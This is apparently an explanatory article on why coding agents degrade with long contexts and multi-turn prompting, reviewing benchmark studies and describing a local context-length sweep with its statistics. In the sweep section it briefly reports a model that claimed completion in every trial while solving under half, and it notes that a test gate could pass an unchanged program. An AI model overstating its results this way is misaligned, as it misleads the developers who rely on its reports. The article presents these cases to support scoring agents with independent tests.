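In WitnessGym, a longer case has more steps between the test and the bug, which would make it harder for a human programmer too. GraphWalks also gets harder with length because, as Chroma points out, a longer input means a bigger graph to trace. A lower score at a million tokens therefore reflects both more text and more work. A long session also involves more steps, which is another reason it may fail.

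Harder tasks can lower scores even when the length stays the same. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports on six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, with synthetic tasks that were all 128,000 tokens long. Several models did quite well on the basic versions, but performance collapsed for all of them as the tasks became more difficult. A single effective length for one of these models would therefore be right for some tasks at 128,000 tokens and badly wrong for others.

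In agent tasks, the length can also change how the agent works. *LOCA-bench* (2026) gives agents the same kind of task in environments with increasing amounts of information. Most models passed over 70% of tasks at 8,000 tokens, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 96%, but accuracy fell quickly as the environment grew. From around 32,000 tokens, the gap between the leading commercial models and the open ones widened until the commercial models were two to three times as accurate. The number of tool calls rose with the size of the environment up to about 96,000 tokens, then levelled off even though there was more to read. The stronger models retrieved far more tool output. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from agents that stopped looking too early, rather than from agents that misused text already in the context.

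A test can separate the effect of length from that of difficulty by keeping the task identical and adding text around it. The added text has to be realistic, because its content also affects performance. Chroma cites an experiment in which a model tracked the contents of a Python list. Extra list operations that cancelled each other out hurt performance more than extra print statements, although neither changed the answer.

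### A local sweep

A sweep runs the same tasks at several context sizes and compares the pass rates. It can measure the usable length for a specific model, harness and project, which no public benchmark can. The procedure below uses the user's own work as the test set.

1. Collect tasks the project has already completed, such as past bug fixes, each with tests that decide whether a new attempt succeeded. Leave out tasks the agent never solves in a fresh session, because length can't make them any worse. Then measure the fresh-session pass rate again, since tasks chosen because they passed once will do slightly worse on average the second time.
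2. Prepare the padding. Have the agent read files and run tests in other parts of the same project until the history reaches the wanted size, save the session, and start each task from a copy. The padding should not change any files, or the history will contain outdated code. It should not include the solution either.
3. Write down the threshold and the rule for applying it before the first run. Otherwise it is too easy to pick the threshold that suits the result.
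4. Run every task several times at every size, each time with a clean copy of the project and the same model version and reasoning setting. Turn off automatic compaction, which would shorten the padding without notice.
5. Record the context size at the start and end of each run from the provider's own token counts, because different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. A task that starts at 200,000 tokens may end at 250,000.
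6. Score each run with the tests, never with the agent's own report. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a model that submitted work in 100% of its trials but solved only 44% of them when an outside check decided.

Suppose a team runs each of 40 tasks five times at each context size, for 200 runs per size. It decides beforehand that the agent must pass at least 50% of runs. A size meets the threshold if the whole 95% confidence interval for its pass rate lies above 50%, and fails if the whole interval lies below. Otherwise, the result is undecided.

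At one size, 120 of the 200 runs pass, or 60%. If all 200 runs were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 points.

That is the minimum, because the runs are not independent. An easy task tends to pass all five times and a hard one to fail all five. In the extreme case where every task always passes or always fails, the repeats add no information and the team really has 40 results, with a standard error of √(0.24 / 40) = 7.7 points. For *n* tasks with *k* runs each, the general formula is

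standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) / (*nk*) ),

where *p* is the pass rate and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same task, from 0 to 1. There is no need to estimate *ρ* separately. The team can work out a pass rate for each task, take the standard deviation of the 40 rates and divide it by √40. If *ρ* is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.38 and the standard error is 6.0 points. With invented pass counts and the same *ρ* at every size, the results might be:

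| Padding in tokens | Runs passed | Pass rate | Standard error | 95% interval | At a 50% threshold |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| None | 140 of 200 | 70% | 5.6 | 59–81% | Meets it |
| 100,000 | 134 of 200 | 67% | 5.8 | 56–78% | Meets it |
| 200,000 | 120 of 200 | 60% | 6.0 | 48–72% | Undecided |
| 400,000 | 70 of 200 | 35% | 5.8 | 24–46% | Fails |

The effective context length for these tasks is at least 100,000 tokens and less than 400,000. If the team had used the 3.5-point figure, it would also have accepted 200,000 tokens, but its measurements weren't precise enough to justify that.

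To settle the undecided size, the team should add tasks rather than more runs per task. With 120 tasks and five runs each, the standard error falls to 3.5 points, and a 60% pass rate clears the threshold. Spending the same 600 runs on the original 40 tasks, with 15 runs each, lowers the standard error only to 5.7 points.

To test only whether length does any harm, the team can use less data by comparing each task's results at different lengths. Jarmak recommends this kind of comparison because it leaves out the differences between easy and hard tasks. In the example, the pass rate drops by 10 points between no padding and 200,000 tokens. Treating the two sizes as unrelated samples gives that drop a standard error of 8.2 points, too large to rule out chance. If the 40 per-task differences have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error is 4.0, and the drop is probably real.

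The threshold should also reflect how people will use the agent. If every task had the same 60% chance of success on each run, at least one of five attempts would succeed 99% of the time, and all five would succeed 8% of the time. The first figure matters to a developer who reruns failed attempts and has good tests to recognise a success. The second is closer to what matters for someone who lets an agent work overnight on a chain of dependent changes.

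Long contexts are expensive to test because the harness resends the padding with every model call. An agent that makes 20 calls with 400,000 tokens of history reads 8 million tokens, and 200 runs come to 1.6 billion. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists that model's cached input at $0.40 per million tokens, doubled for requests with more than 272,000 input tokens. Even if every token came from the cache, the re-reading alone would cost $1,280 at 400,000 tokens, compared with $320 at 200,000. A team can save money by first testing the largest size it would use, and testing smaller ones only if that one fails.

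The result applies to the model version and harness settings used in the sweep. After an update as uneven as the one from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the team would have to run the tasks again. It can reuse the saved sessions as long as they still match the project's code.

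## What many rounds of prompting do to the code

People rarely give an agent a whole task in a single message, as a sweep with padded sessions does. They ask for a function, look at it, add a condition they forgot to mention, then ask for input checks or a faster version. Two experiments measured how such rounds affect code. One spread a task's description over several messages, and the other repeatedly asked for changes to working code. Most of the coding conversations in both were probably a few thousand tokens long, so context rot explains little of the damage.

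### A task that arrives in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do a task as well when the details arrive over several messages as when the user describes it all at once. ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, named it an outstanding paper.

Laban and colleagues took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, covering Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, school maths, table captions and document summaries. A language model split each instruction into pieces with one detail each, and the researchers checked and edited the result by hand. One Python task is to write a function, `below_zero`, that takes a list of deposits and withdrawals and reports whether the balance ever falls below zero. In the split version in the 2026 conference paper, the first message requests only a function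 that checks whether an account ever goes below zero. Later messages add the input format, the starting balance, the values to return and two examples.

Each conversation followed the same procedure:

1. A simulated user, played by the small model GPT-4o-mini, sends the first piece.
2. The model under test replies however it likes. Nothing warns it that more details will follow.
3. If the reply contains a complete solution, the software extracts it and scores it. For code, that means running the benchmark's tests.
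4. If the solution is correct, the conversation ends. Otherwise the simulated user picks the piece that best fits the exchange so far, rewords it lightly and sends it.
5. The conversation also ends when no pieces are left.

Every task also ran as a single message, once in its original wording and once with all the pieces listed as bullet points. The bullet list is the control. If a model does well on the list but badly in the conversation, the drop is not simply due to information lost when the task was split.

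Fifteen models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran each version of each task ten times, producing more than 200,000 conversations. All of them did worse in conversation than with the original instruction, losing an average of 39% of their original-instruction scores. GPT-4.1 kept 75% of its single-message score on Python functions and 49% on database queries, and averaged 62% across the six kinds of task. With the bullet lists, the models kept 95% of their original scores.

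The scoring favours the conversations, so the true loss may be larger. A model gets one attempt at a single-message task, but in a conversation it can try after every message, and Laban and colleagues count its best attempt.

### Results on Python functions

The coding part used 100 problems, 45 from HumanEval and 55 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest exercises. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed the tests for seven of the models, and the average for all fifteen.

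| Model | Original instruction | Bullet list | Spread over messages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 88.4 | 82.9 | 61.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| o3 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 53.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0 | 76.2 | 65.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4 | 97.1 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0 | 52.7 | 51.6 |
| Average of 15 models | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |

The average fell by 21.4 points, or 30%, compared with 39% for all six kinds of task. The bullet list alone lowered it by about 6.5 points, so that part of the drop comes from the rewording, as does almost all of Llama 3.3 70B's drop. The rewording did not hurt o3, which lost 34 points because of the conversation.

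All of these models are from spring 2025 or earlier. Laban later tested models from GPT-5 onward, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average loss fell from 39% to 33%. The largest gains were in Python, where some models lost only 10% to 20%. Spreading a task over several messages still hurt performance, but the older figures overstate the loss on code for at least some newer models.

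### Lost ability and lost reliability

Laban and colleagues use the ten runs of each task to divide the loss into two parts. Aptitude, the 90th percentile of the ten scores, measures how well the model does on a good run. Unreliability, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, measures how far apart good and bad runs are. When the task arrived in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst runs of the same task typically ended about 50 points apart.

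These measures can mislead on code, where each run scores either 0 or 100. Suppose a model passes all ten runs of a task from a single message but only five of ten in conversation. Its average falls from 100 to 50, its aptitude stays at 100, and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. If it passed only two runs in conversation, its aptitude and unreliability would still both be 100. The 16% drop therefore means that models could still solve most of the tasks on some runs, not that their chance of solving them fell by only 16%.

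Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is, did not fix the problem. Going from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 with the original instructions, but in conversation unreliability stayed around 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also 0. Small differences remain at that setting, and one changed word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

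### How the conversations went wrong

Models often wrote a complete solution before the user had made clear what they wanted. In the Python and maths conversations, models averaged 30.9% when their first full answer came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4% when it came in the last fifth. The pattern held for nearly every model, but the timing was up to the model, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the problems.

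Correct Python solutions were also longer when they came from conversations, averaging 850 characters against 668 from the original instructions. Laban and colleagues attribute the extra 27% to assumptions that the model wrote into an early version and never removed. A developer who gets working code after five corrections may therefore have a longer program than one who gave all the details at the start.

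The researchers regrouped the pieces of 31 tasks so that the same information arrived in one to eight messages, and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models became unreliable as soon as there were two messages, and further splitting made little difference. Multiple messages did not cause harm by themselves. Neither model did notably worse at translating a German document when it arrived two sentences at a time than when it arrived whole, because a new sentence does not change the translation of the earlier ones, whereas a new requirement can change an entire function.

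Reminders helped, but not enough. In one variant, the simulated user restated every piece in a final message, and in another, it restated all the earlier pieces in every message. The averages below cover the Python, database, tool-call and maths tasks.

| Version | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Bullet list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Spread over messages | 50.4 | 59.1 |
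| Spread, with reminders in every message | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Spread, with a final message restating everything | 66.5 | 76.6 |

GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with the final message than with the bullet list, although the two contained essentially the same text. The difference was the conversation before the final message, which included the model's own wrong answers. This is a reason to consider removing the model's earlier replies, since a reminder leaves them in place.

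### Misread intent as the cause

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept the drop but attribute it to models misjudging what the user means rather than to unreliability. Developers train models to be helpful and discourage evasive answers, so when details are missing, a model fills them in with what a typical user would want and offers a provisional solution. If the user then sends the next detail without objecting, the model treats this as approval of its guess, even though the user may only have been adding information.

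They split the chance of a correct response into two factors:

P(response | conversation) = Σ P(response | intent) × P(intent | conversation),

where the sum runs over everything the user might have meant. The first factor is the model's skill once it knows the goal, and the second is how well it infers the goal from the conversation. If a model solves 90% of problems whose goal it has understood, but infers the right goal only 55% of the time, it will succeed in about half of its conversations. Its skill has not changed.

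As a remedy, the researchers put a second model call, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator rewrites the whole conversation as one complete request for the assistant to answer. Another model writes the mediator's rules by comparing failed conversations with single-message versions that succeeded. These comparisons used five tasks of each kind, which the researchers left out of the test. The results on Python functions were as follows.

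| Model | Original instruction | Spread over messages | With mediator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.2 | 51.4 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.2 | 39.4 | 69.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 98.3 | 78.4 | 86.1 |

For GPT-4o-mini, a plain summary of the conversation raised the score only to 57.1%, and a memory system that stored and retrieved facts about the user reached 52.8%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had the facts but could not determine how to apply them.

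However, the mediator both states the request clearly and keeps the assistant from seeing its own earlier answers. One rule in the published example tells the mediator to collect details only from the user and ignore the AI's responses. The improvement therefore fits both the misread-intent explanation and the simpler one that wrong answers in the history mislead the model. Rewriting the request while leaving the old answers in place would help distinguish between the two explanations.

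Their theoretical argument is weaker than the experiment. They claim that larger models and better training can't close the gap because the missing information is not in the conversation. That is true after the first message, but by the last message of these test conversations the model has everything it needs. They also cite a loss that stays at about 60% across models, but in Laban and colleagues' results 60% is roughly the share of the score that models kept.

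GPT-5.2's fall from 83.2% to 39.4% is also far larger than the 10% to 20% drop The Decoder reports for some recent models on Python. The set-ups differ, since Liu and colleagues sent the pieces in a fixed, logical order, and GPT-5.2 may be one of the models that improved less.

### Training a model to wait

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, treat the gap as a habit that training can change. Their starting point is that the same model solves the problem when it gets the same details in one message, so it can serve as its own teacher. The training has two stages:

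1. The model practises on conversations in which the right reply to an incomplete request is to wait or to ask for a specific missing detail. The last reply in each is a correct answer that the same model gave when it saw all the pieces at once.
2. An untrained copy of the model, the teacher, sees all the pieces in one message. The copy in training, the student, sees them spread over a conversation that includes its own replies. At each token of the final answer, the training compares the probabilities that the two assign to the possible next tokens, and adjusts the student to bring them closer.

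The tests covered five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. On the maths conversations, the trained models reached 92% to 100% of the accuracy that the original models had with the bullet list in a single message. Microsoft's Phi-4, the largest of the five, originally scored 89.4% with the list and 61.2% in conversation. Training raised its conversation score to 82.4%, which is 92% of its original list score and closes three quarters of the gap. For Llama-3.1-8B, the practice conversations alone raised accuracy in conversation from 44.7% to 55.6%. Adding the comparison with the teacher raised it to 71.7%, level with its 71.5% on the list.

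This result contradicts the claim that training can't close the gap, at least for small models and cooperative simulated users. Chen and colleagues also tried four ways to make the original models hold back until they had every detail, without training them. These measures, which included a rule in the system prompt and a separate judge that blocked early answers, helped only marginally or made results worse.

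Nobody has shown that the method works for writing programs, because Chen and colleagues did not use the Python tasks. The closest evidence is from database queries. After a short extra round of training on that task, Phi-4's score in conversation rose from 38.5% to 82.2%, compared with 85.0% with the bullet list. The simulated users also never changed their minds, as developers often do about code, except in a small preliminary test in which they corrected false values.

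The same paper gives the clearest sign that length isn't the cause. Before training, the average maths conversation was between 975 and 1,905 tokens long, depending on the model. That is shorter than a single source file, yet the models lost at least 31% of their accuracy.

### Requests that break working code

Laban and colleagues' conversations stop at the first correct answer, so they can't show whether the next message would have broken it. Ma, Huang and colleagues (*Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, 2026) continued past that point. For each of 542 short Python problems, 164 from HumanEval+ and 378 from MBPP+ (two benchmarks with extended tests), they sent the same eight requests in the same order. Every request after the first told the model to keep what it had already built. The model saw the full conversation each time and returned the complete program.

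After every turn, the researchers ran the benchmark's original tests. From turn 6, when the function becomes part of a class, they changed only how the tests call it. The table gives the average percentage of tests that passed.

| Turn and request | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Qwen3 32B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Write the function | 90.2 | 87.6 | 84.5 | 72.7 | 77.5 | 76.1 |
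| 2. Reject invalid input | 79.9 | 81.3 | 75.4 | 62.8 | 71.3 | 63.0 |
| 3. Accept numbers written as text | 75.9 | 80.4 | 63.5 | 49.5 | 24.7 | 49.5 |
| 4. Add caching | 75.1 | 78.4 | 62.4 | 59.3 | 47.6 | 47.8 |
| 5. Add a new feature | 75.1 | 78.5 | 62.3 | 63.8 | 51.4 | 47.8 |
| 6. Turn it into a class | 74.9 | 78.5 | 61.8 | 66.5 | 56.8 | 47.4 |
| 7. Add logging and statistics | 74.8 | 78.3 | 58.8 | 59.7 | 49.9 | 47.7 |
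| 8. Speed up the algorithm | 72.4 | 75.8 | 55.0 | 57.9 | 51.7 | 31.6 |

All six models scored lower at the end than at the start. Depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of the problems ended with fewer passing tests than at turn 1. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each broke something in nearly half of the problems they had solved perfectly at the first turn, although only 2% to 3% of those ended with every test failing. For Llama-3.1-8B, about a third of such problems ended with every test failing.

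GPT-4o lost 17.8 points in all, 14.3 of them by turn 3, when the conversation was still short. From turn 3 to turn 7 it lost only about one more point. The losses came with particular kinds of request, especially those for input checks and new input formats. In Ma and colleagues' figures, Qwen3 climbs from 49.5% at turn 3 to 66.5% at turn 6, and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 from 24.7% to 56.8%, although they write that no model shows a sustained recovery. Each request made the model write the program out again, which can repair old mistakes as well as add new ones.

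### One function through three requests

The `below_zero` function in Laban and colleagues' example is also a HumanEval problem, so it can show how the requests conflict. The code here is an illustration, not output from the study.

At turn 1, the function adds up the transactions and returns `True` as soon as the balance drops below zero. At turn 2, the user asks for an error when the input is not a list of whole numbers. The model may also add a check that rejects an empty list. That would break a valid case, because an account can have no transactions, and the original function correctly returned `False` for it.

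Suppose the model avoids that mistake and checks only for whole numbers. At turn 3, the function must also accept numbers written as text, such as `"5"`. The check from turn 2 rejects text, so the function has to convert text to numbers before the check. If the model puts the conversion after the check, the function still rejects `"5"`, and if it deletes the check, the function no longer meets the turn 2 requirement.

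At turn 4, the user asks for caching, so that the function stores each result and returns it when the same input comes again. Looking in the cache first seems sensible, because it saves the most work:

```python
_cache = {}

def below_zero(ops):
    key = tuple(ops)
    if key in _cache:                                 # turn 4
        return _cache[key]
    ops = [int(x) if isinstance(x, str) else x for x in ops]  # turn 3
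    if not all(isinstance(x, int) for x in ops):      # turn 2
        raise TypeError("transactions must be whole numbers")
    balance, result = 0, False
    for x in ops:
        balance += x
        if balance < 0:
            result = True
            break
    _cache[key] = result
    return result
```

Python treats `1` and `1.0` as the same key. After a call with `[1, -2]`, a call with `[1.0, -2.0]` finds the stored result and returns `True`, although turn 2 requires an error for decimals. If the decimal call came first, it would raise the error. The code has all three features but runs them in the wrong order.

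The tests in Ma and colleagues' study come from the original benchmarks and check what the function did at turn 1, so they would miss the skipped validation, though they would probably catch the rejected empty list. The table therefore measures how much of the original behaviour survived, and the code may have broken later requirements more often than the table shows. A model that ignored every request from turn 2 to turn 5 would keep its turn 1 score.

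### Conflicts outnumber lost requirements

Four of the researchers each compared the same 384 failing programs with their last passing versions and labelled why the tests failed. All four agreed on 277 programs, and their overall agreement was substantial.

| Kind of failure | Share of labelled cases |
|---|---:|
| Conflict between turns | 55.7% |
| of which new checks reject valid input | 28.6% |
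| of which new logic contradicts old logic | 26.6% |
| Lost context | 21.1% |
| Growing code (mostly syntax errors or cut-off programs) | 10.7% |
| Wrong from the first turn | 12.5% |

The cases in the last row are not regressions. Conflicts between turns make up 64% of the other cases, and lost context makes up 24%. In a conflict, the model carried out the new request in a way that did not fit the existing code. In lost context cases, the model dropped or overwrote a requirement from an earlier turn, or kept the function's structure but not its details.

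The labels are based on the code and the test results, which don't show what the model used from its context. A check that rejects empty lists could be a precaution just as easily as a sign that the model overlooked the original description. The sample may also overstate early mistakes, because a fault from turn 2 that stays in the program makes every later version fail, and each failing version could enter the sample. The split is reasonable evidence that forgetting is not the main problem in short conversations, but the proportions could be quite different in a session with 300,000 tokens of history.

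### Reminding the model or re-running the tests

Ma and colleagues tried two remedies, each for a different cause. The first puts a short list of all earlier requirements at the top of every new request, which should help a model that has lost track of them.

The second, a verification gate, runs the tests after every turn from the second onward. If the pass rate is lower than after the previous turn, and an earlier passing version exists, the gate rejects the new program. The model then gets the number of failed tests, the full text of the last passing version and the current request, and has one chance to try again. The gate keeps the second attempt if it passes at least as many tests as the first. Otherwise the conversation continues with the first attempt, despite its lower pass rate.

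The researchers tested both remedies on all 542 problems, but only with DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model and remedy | Turn 1 | Turn 8 | Drop in points | Problems with regression |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3, none | 87.6 | 75.8 | 11.8 | 43.2% |
| Reminders | 91.2 | 80.1 | 11.1 | 36.7% |
| Tests with rollback | 91.1 | 87.9 | 3.2 | 12.5% |
| Both | 90.5 | 87.0 | 3.5 | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 76.1 | 31.6 | 44.5 | 72.9% |
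| Reminders | 76.1 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 68.3% |
| Tests with rollback | 76.1 | 47.3 | 28.8 | 54.8% |
| Both | 76.1 | 42.3 | 33.8 | 59.4% |

DeepSeek-V3's scores at turn 1 differ by up to 3.6 points between runs, although neither remedy starts before turn 2. Ma and colleagues attribute this to variation in the commercial service, which doesn't always return the same answer to the same prompt. It is therefore fairer to compare how far scores drop within each run. By that measure, reminders did almost nothing for DeepSeek-V3, while the tests removed most of the loss. The same variation makes it unsafe to rank GPT-4o against DeepSeek-V3 at turn 8, where they are 3.4 points apart.

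Reminders worked better in Laban and colleagues' experiment, where the model had to assemble a task from scattered details. A final restatement raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%. In the regression study, the model had already turned each requirement into code before the next one arrived, and repeating an earlier requirement does not reveal that new code conflicts with it.

Part of the gate's advantage comes from using the same tests that produce the final score. It also doesn't check whether the second attempt carried out the new request, so a model that returned the old program unchanged would usually pass. In a real project, the benefit depends on how much of the wanted behaviour the tests cover, and each new requirement needs its own test before the next request. The gate adds a modest amount of work, triggering about once per eight-turn conversation with DeepSeek-V3 and 2.3 times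 with Llama-3.1-8B.

### How far the results carry over

Fixed requests can be unnatural, since few people would ask for caching and usage statistics on a one-line function. *CodeChat-Eval* (Guo, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2026) instead drew on instructions from real conversations between developers and models, and used a model to check that each one fitted the current code. It started from the same 542 problems and ran ten turns with eight models. Every follow-up asked for a change that should not change the function's behaviour, such as removing comments or avoiding recursion.

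The share of programs that passed all their tests still fell, by 19.2% for GPT-5 Nano and by as much as 69.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Requests to change the underlying logic did the most harm, followed by requests to add something. Guo and colleagues also had a model judge whether each program followed the latest instruction, which the regression study did not check. Both studies found a decline, but they used the same problems and tests, so they don't show that it extends to other kinds of code.

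The newest of the six models in Ma and colleagues' study dates from spring 2025, and GPT-5 Nano is a small model. Both studies use single functions, while an agent in a real project edits several files, runs the tests and reads the errors. Agents that run the tests and read the errors after every change already have part of the verification gate. The conversations also filled little of the context window. GPT-4o's eight programs for one problem averaged 369 lines in total, perhaps 4,000 tokens of a 128,000-token window. Neither study measures how often a long session breaks earlier code because of its length.

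The regression study also has no counterpart to the bullet list, so it can't separate the difficulty of the requirements from the effect of spreading them over several messages. Code that validates its input, converts text, caches results, keeps statistics and runs fast is harder to write than the original function, even for someone who knows all the requirements at the start. A researcher could put all eight requests into one message and run the same tests on the answer. If GPT-4o then scored about 72%, the requirements would account for the loss, whereas a score of about 90% would mean that spreading them out was the cause.

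## How to tell whether length is the cause of a failing session

When a session starts to go wrong after several hours, the context may be too long, but the agent has also taken many steps, has had more time to make mistakes, and may have reached a harder part of the task. Any of these can make it fail, as can an update to the assistant. Restarting can fix several of these problems, so a recovery after a restart does not prove that the context was too long.

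### What developers report

*Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 266 publications on vibe coding, the practice of describing software in plain language and letting a model write and revise the code. Ninety-six of them describe how sessions develop. Forty-nine mention repeated prompts and patches that never fix the problem, 46 mention a model losing earlier context, and 29 mention sessions that lose momentum after a failure, a misunderstanding or trouble with a tool. One developer complained that the model "forgets what the outcome was supposed to be".

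These figures count publications, not sessions. Siddeeq and colleagues note that the evidence shows such problems occur, but not how often or under which conditions. The word "forgetting" also assumes a cause. The developer saw the agent ignore something, and an agent can ignore an instruction for reasons unrelated to the length of the history.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search logs of 20,574 real sessions in 1,639 software projects for breakdowns. They counted a breakdown when the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. After a second pass removed cases that the logs didn't support, 16,118 breakdowns remained. The model then assigned each breakdown one or more causes. It attributed 4.3% to lost context, including cases where the agent went back to an earlier interface design or deleted something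 the developer had asked it to keep. The most common cause, at 36.5%, was failure to follow a clear instruction. For 26.9%, the log did not show the cause.

The 4.3% figure is a poor estimate of how often length causes trouble. An agent that breaks a rule from 50 messages ago could be labelled as either lost context or failure to follow an instruction. When two researchers labelled the same 100 cases, they agreed on the cause in 65%, and the model matched their final label in 72%. The researchers also shortened long agent replies before the search, to 5,000 characters per turn in short sessions and as few as 500 in very long ones, so the evidence is thinnest in the sessions where length matters most. The figure also misses problems that developers fixed without mentioning them.

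One result in the logs suggests a cause other than length. After a session with a breakdown, the next session in the same project also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. A new session normally starts with an empty history, so part of the trouble probably comes from something that carries over between sessions, such as a hard task, the state of the code or the developer's way of working.

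### Many steps or a long history

Long tasks can fail even if the model uses its context perfectly, because small error rates compound over dependent steps. If each step succeeds with probability *r*, a task of *H* steps succeeds with probability *r*ᴴ.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, set out to separate the number of steps from the length of the context. Nine models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, kept account balances, followed a variable through a series of assignments, or applied edits to a short string. Each problem had between 2 and 32 operations, and the models attempted it in three forms:

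- In the natural form, each message contained one operation and the model saw the whole history.
- In the compressed form, each message also contained one operation, but the model saw only a window of the history and a state carried over from earlier turns.
- In the padded form, a single prompt contained all the operations. Despite the name, it had no filler text.

The natural form did best at every number of operations. Mittal measured the decline in log-odds, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Each doubling of the number of operations lowered the log-odds by 0.44 in the natural form, 0.69 in the compressed form and 0.40 in the padded form. After one doubling, a model that had succeeded 80% of the time would fall to about 72% in the natural form, which keeps the full history, and to 67% in the compressed form. Mittal concludes that the number of steps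 drives the decline, not the length of the context.

The experiment supports only part of that conclusion. It shows that cutting the history can make things worse, and the padded result shows that the decline doesn't depend on spreading the operations over several messages. But no version kept the operations fixed while adding harmless text, as a padded-length sweep does. The histories also had at most 32 short operations, which is probably tiny compared with a coding session, so context rot had little chance to appear.

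The paper's forecasts for longer tasks are unreliable too. Mittal applies the formula above to an average per-step success rate of 0.61 and gets 42% for an eight-step task, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%.

### When a shorter history helps

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, found a large benefit from replacing the conversation history. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each had 30 conversations of 100 turns. In every turn, the user reported changes to a budget, a warehouse inventory, a set of laboratory containers or a project plan, then asked a question with one exact answer. Şenol tested each model beforehand to find questions of suitable difficulty, so that the effect of harder questions would not be mistaken for the effect of a longer conversation.

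With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. In a second version, the model saw only the current message and a summary of the state so far, which a program had calculated exactly. Accuracy between turns 21 and 100 was 65% to 71%. In conversations whose questions stayed easy throughout, accuracy was 10% to 14% with the full history and 82% to 86% with the summary.

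Şenol and Mittal replaced the history with different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about shortening it. Suppose a model handles each update correctly 95% of the time. If it builds on its own results, the chance that it has made no mistake after 20 updates is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If a program supplies the correct state every time, the model needs to get only one update right, and it has a 95% chance of doing so. Şenol's summary therefore removed the dependence on earlier steps as well as most of the text. Mittal describes no such check on the state in the compressed history, and attributes the loss to the removal of the model's own earlier reasoning.

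Şenol's result is compatible with Mittal's explanation and does not show that length caused the collapse. Şenol acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effects of the history's length, the number of updates and the accumulated errors, because the summary changed all three at once.

Neither study involved writing code, and most of the models were small or several generations old. In a coding session, the nearest equivalent to Şenol's summary is the code on disk and its passing tests. An agent can read the current files instead of reconstructing them from a history of edits, so it may lose track less easily than these models did. Goals, decisions and rejected ideas usually aren't in the files unless someone writes them down.

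### Harder tasks

Coding agents fail at some tasks however the session goes. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 of their attempts to fix reported bugs, with several attempts at many of the tasks. They measured how much the outcome depended on the task, using a statistic that is 1 when all attempts at a task end the same way and about 0 when the task makes no difference. It was between 0.71 and 0.82 for the four combinations of model and harness. A failed session is therefore often a sign of a hard task, and a second attempt will often fail too.

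*ProgramDistill* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated difficulty from length in coding work. The researchers removed the code behind selected features from 26 web applications. An agent then had to restore between one and eight missing features, and it could use a working copy of the application but not read its code. The features depended on one another. For example, a user had to log in before creating an item and create it before changing it.

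Nine models attempted 300 such tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed 100% of the tasks with one missing feature and 64% of those with eight, while Claude Opus 5 fell from 96% to 32%. If Opus 5 had restored each of eight features independently at its 96% rate, it would have completed 72% of the tasks. The further drop to 32% may come from having to make the features fit together, or from later features being harder to restore.

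The contexts also grew, from an average of 47,500 tokens per model call in the median run with one missing feature to 107,500 with eight. Kim and colleagues therefore compared runs with similar context sizes. The table shows the share of tasks completed across all nine models.

| Average context per call | 1 missing feature | 4 missing features | 8 missing features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 40,000–80,000 tokens | 82.6% | 51.8% | 24.2% |
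| 80,000–120,000 tokens | 77.0% | 39.5% | 22.5% |
| 120,000–200,000 tokens | 54.5% | 33.3% | 23.1% |

Success fell steeply in every row as the number of missing features grew, so longer contexts can't explain the whole decline. But runs with longer contexts also did worse when one or four features were missing. The longer context may have hurt these runs, or they may have grown long because the agent was already struggling.

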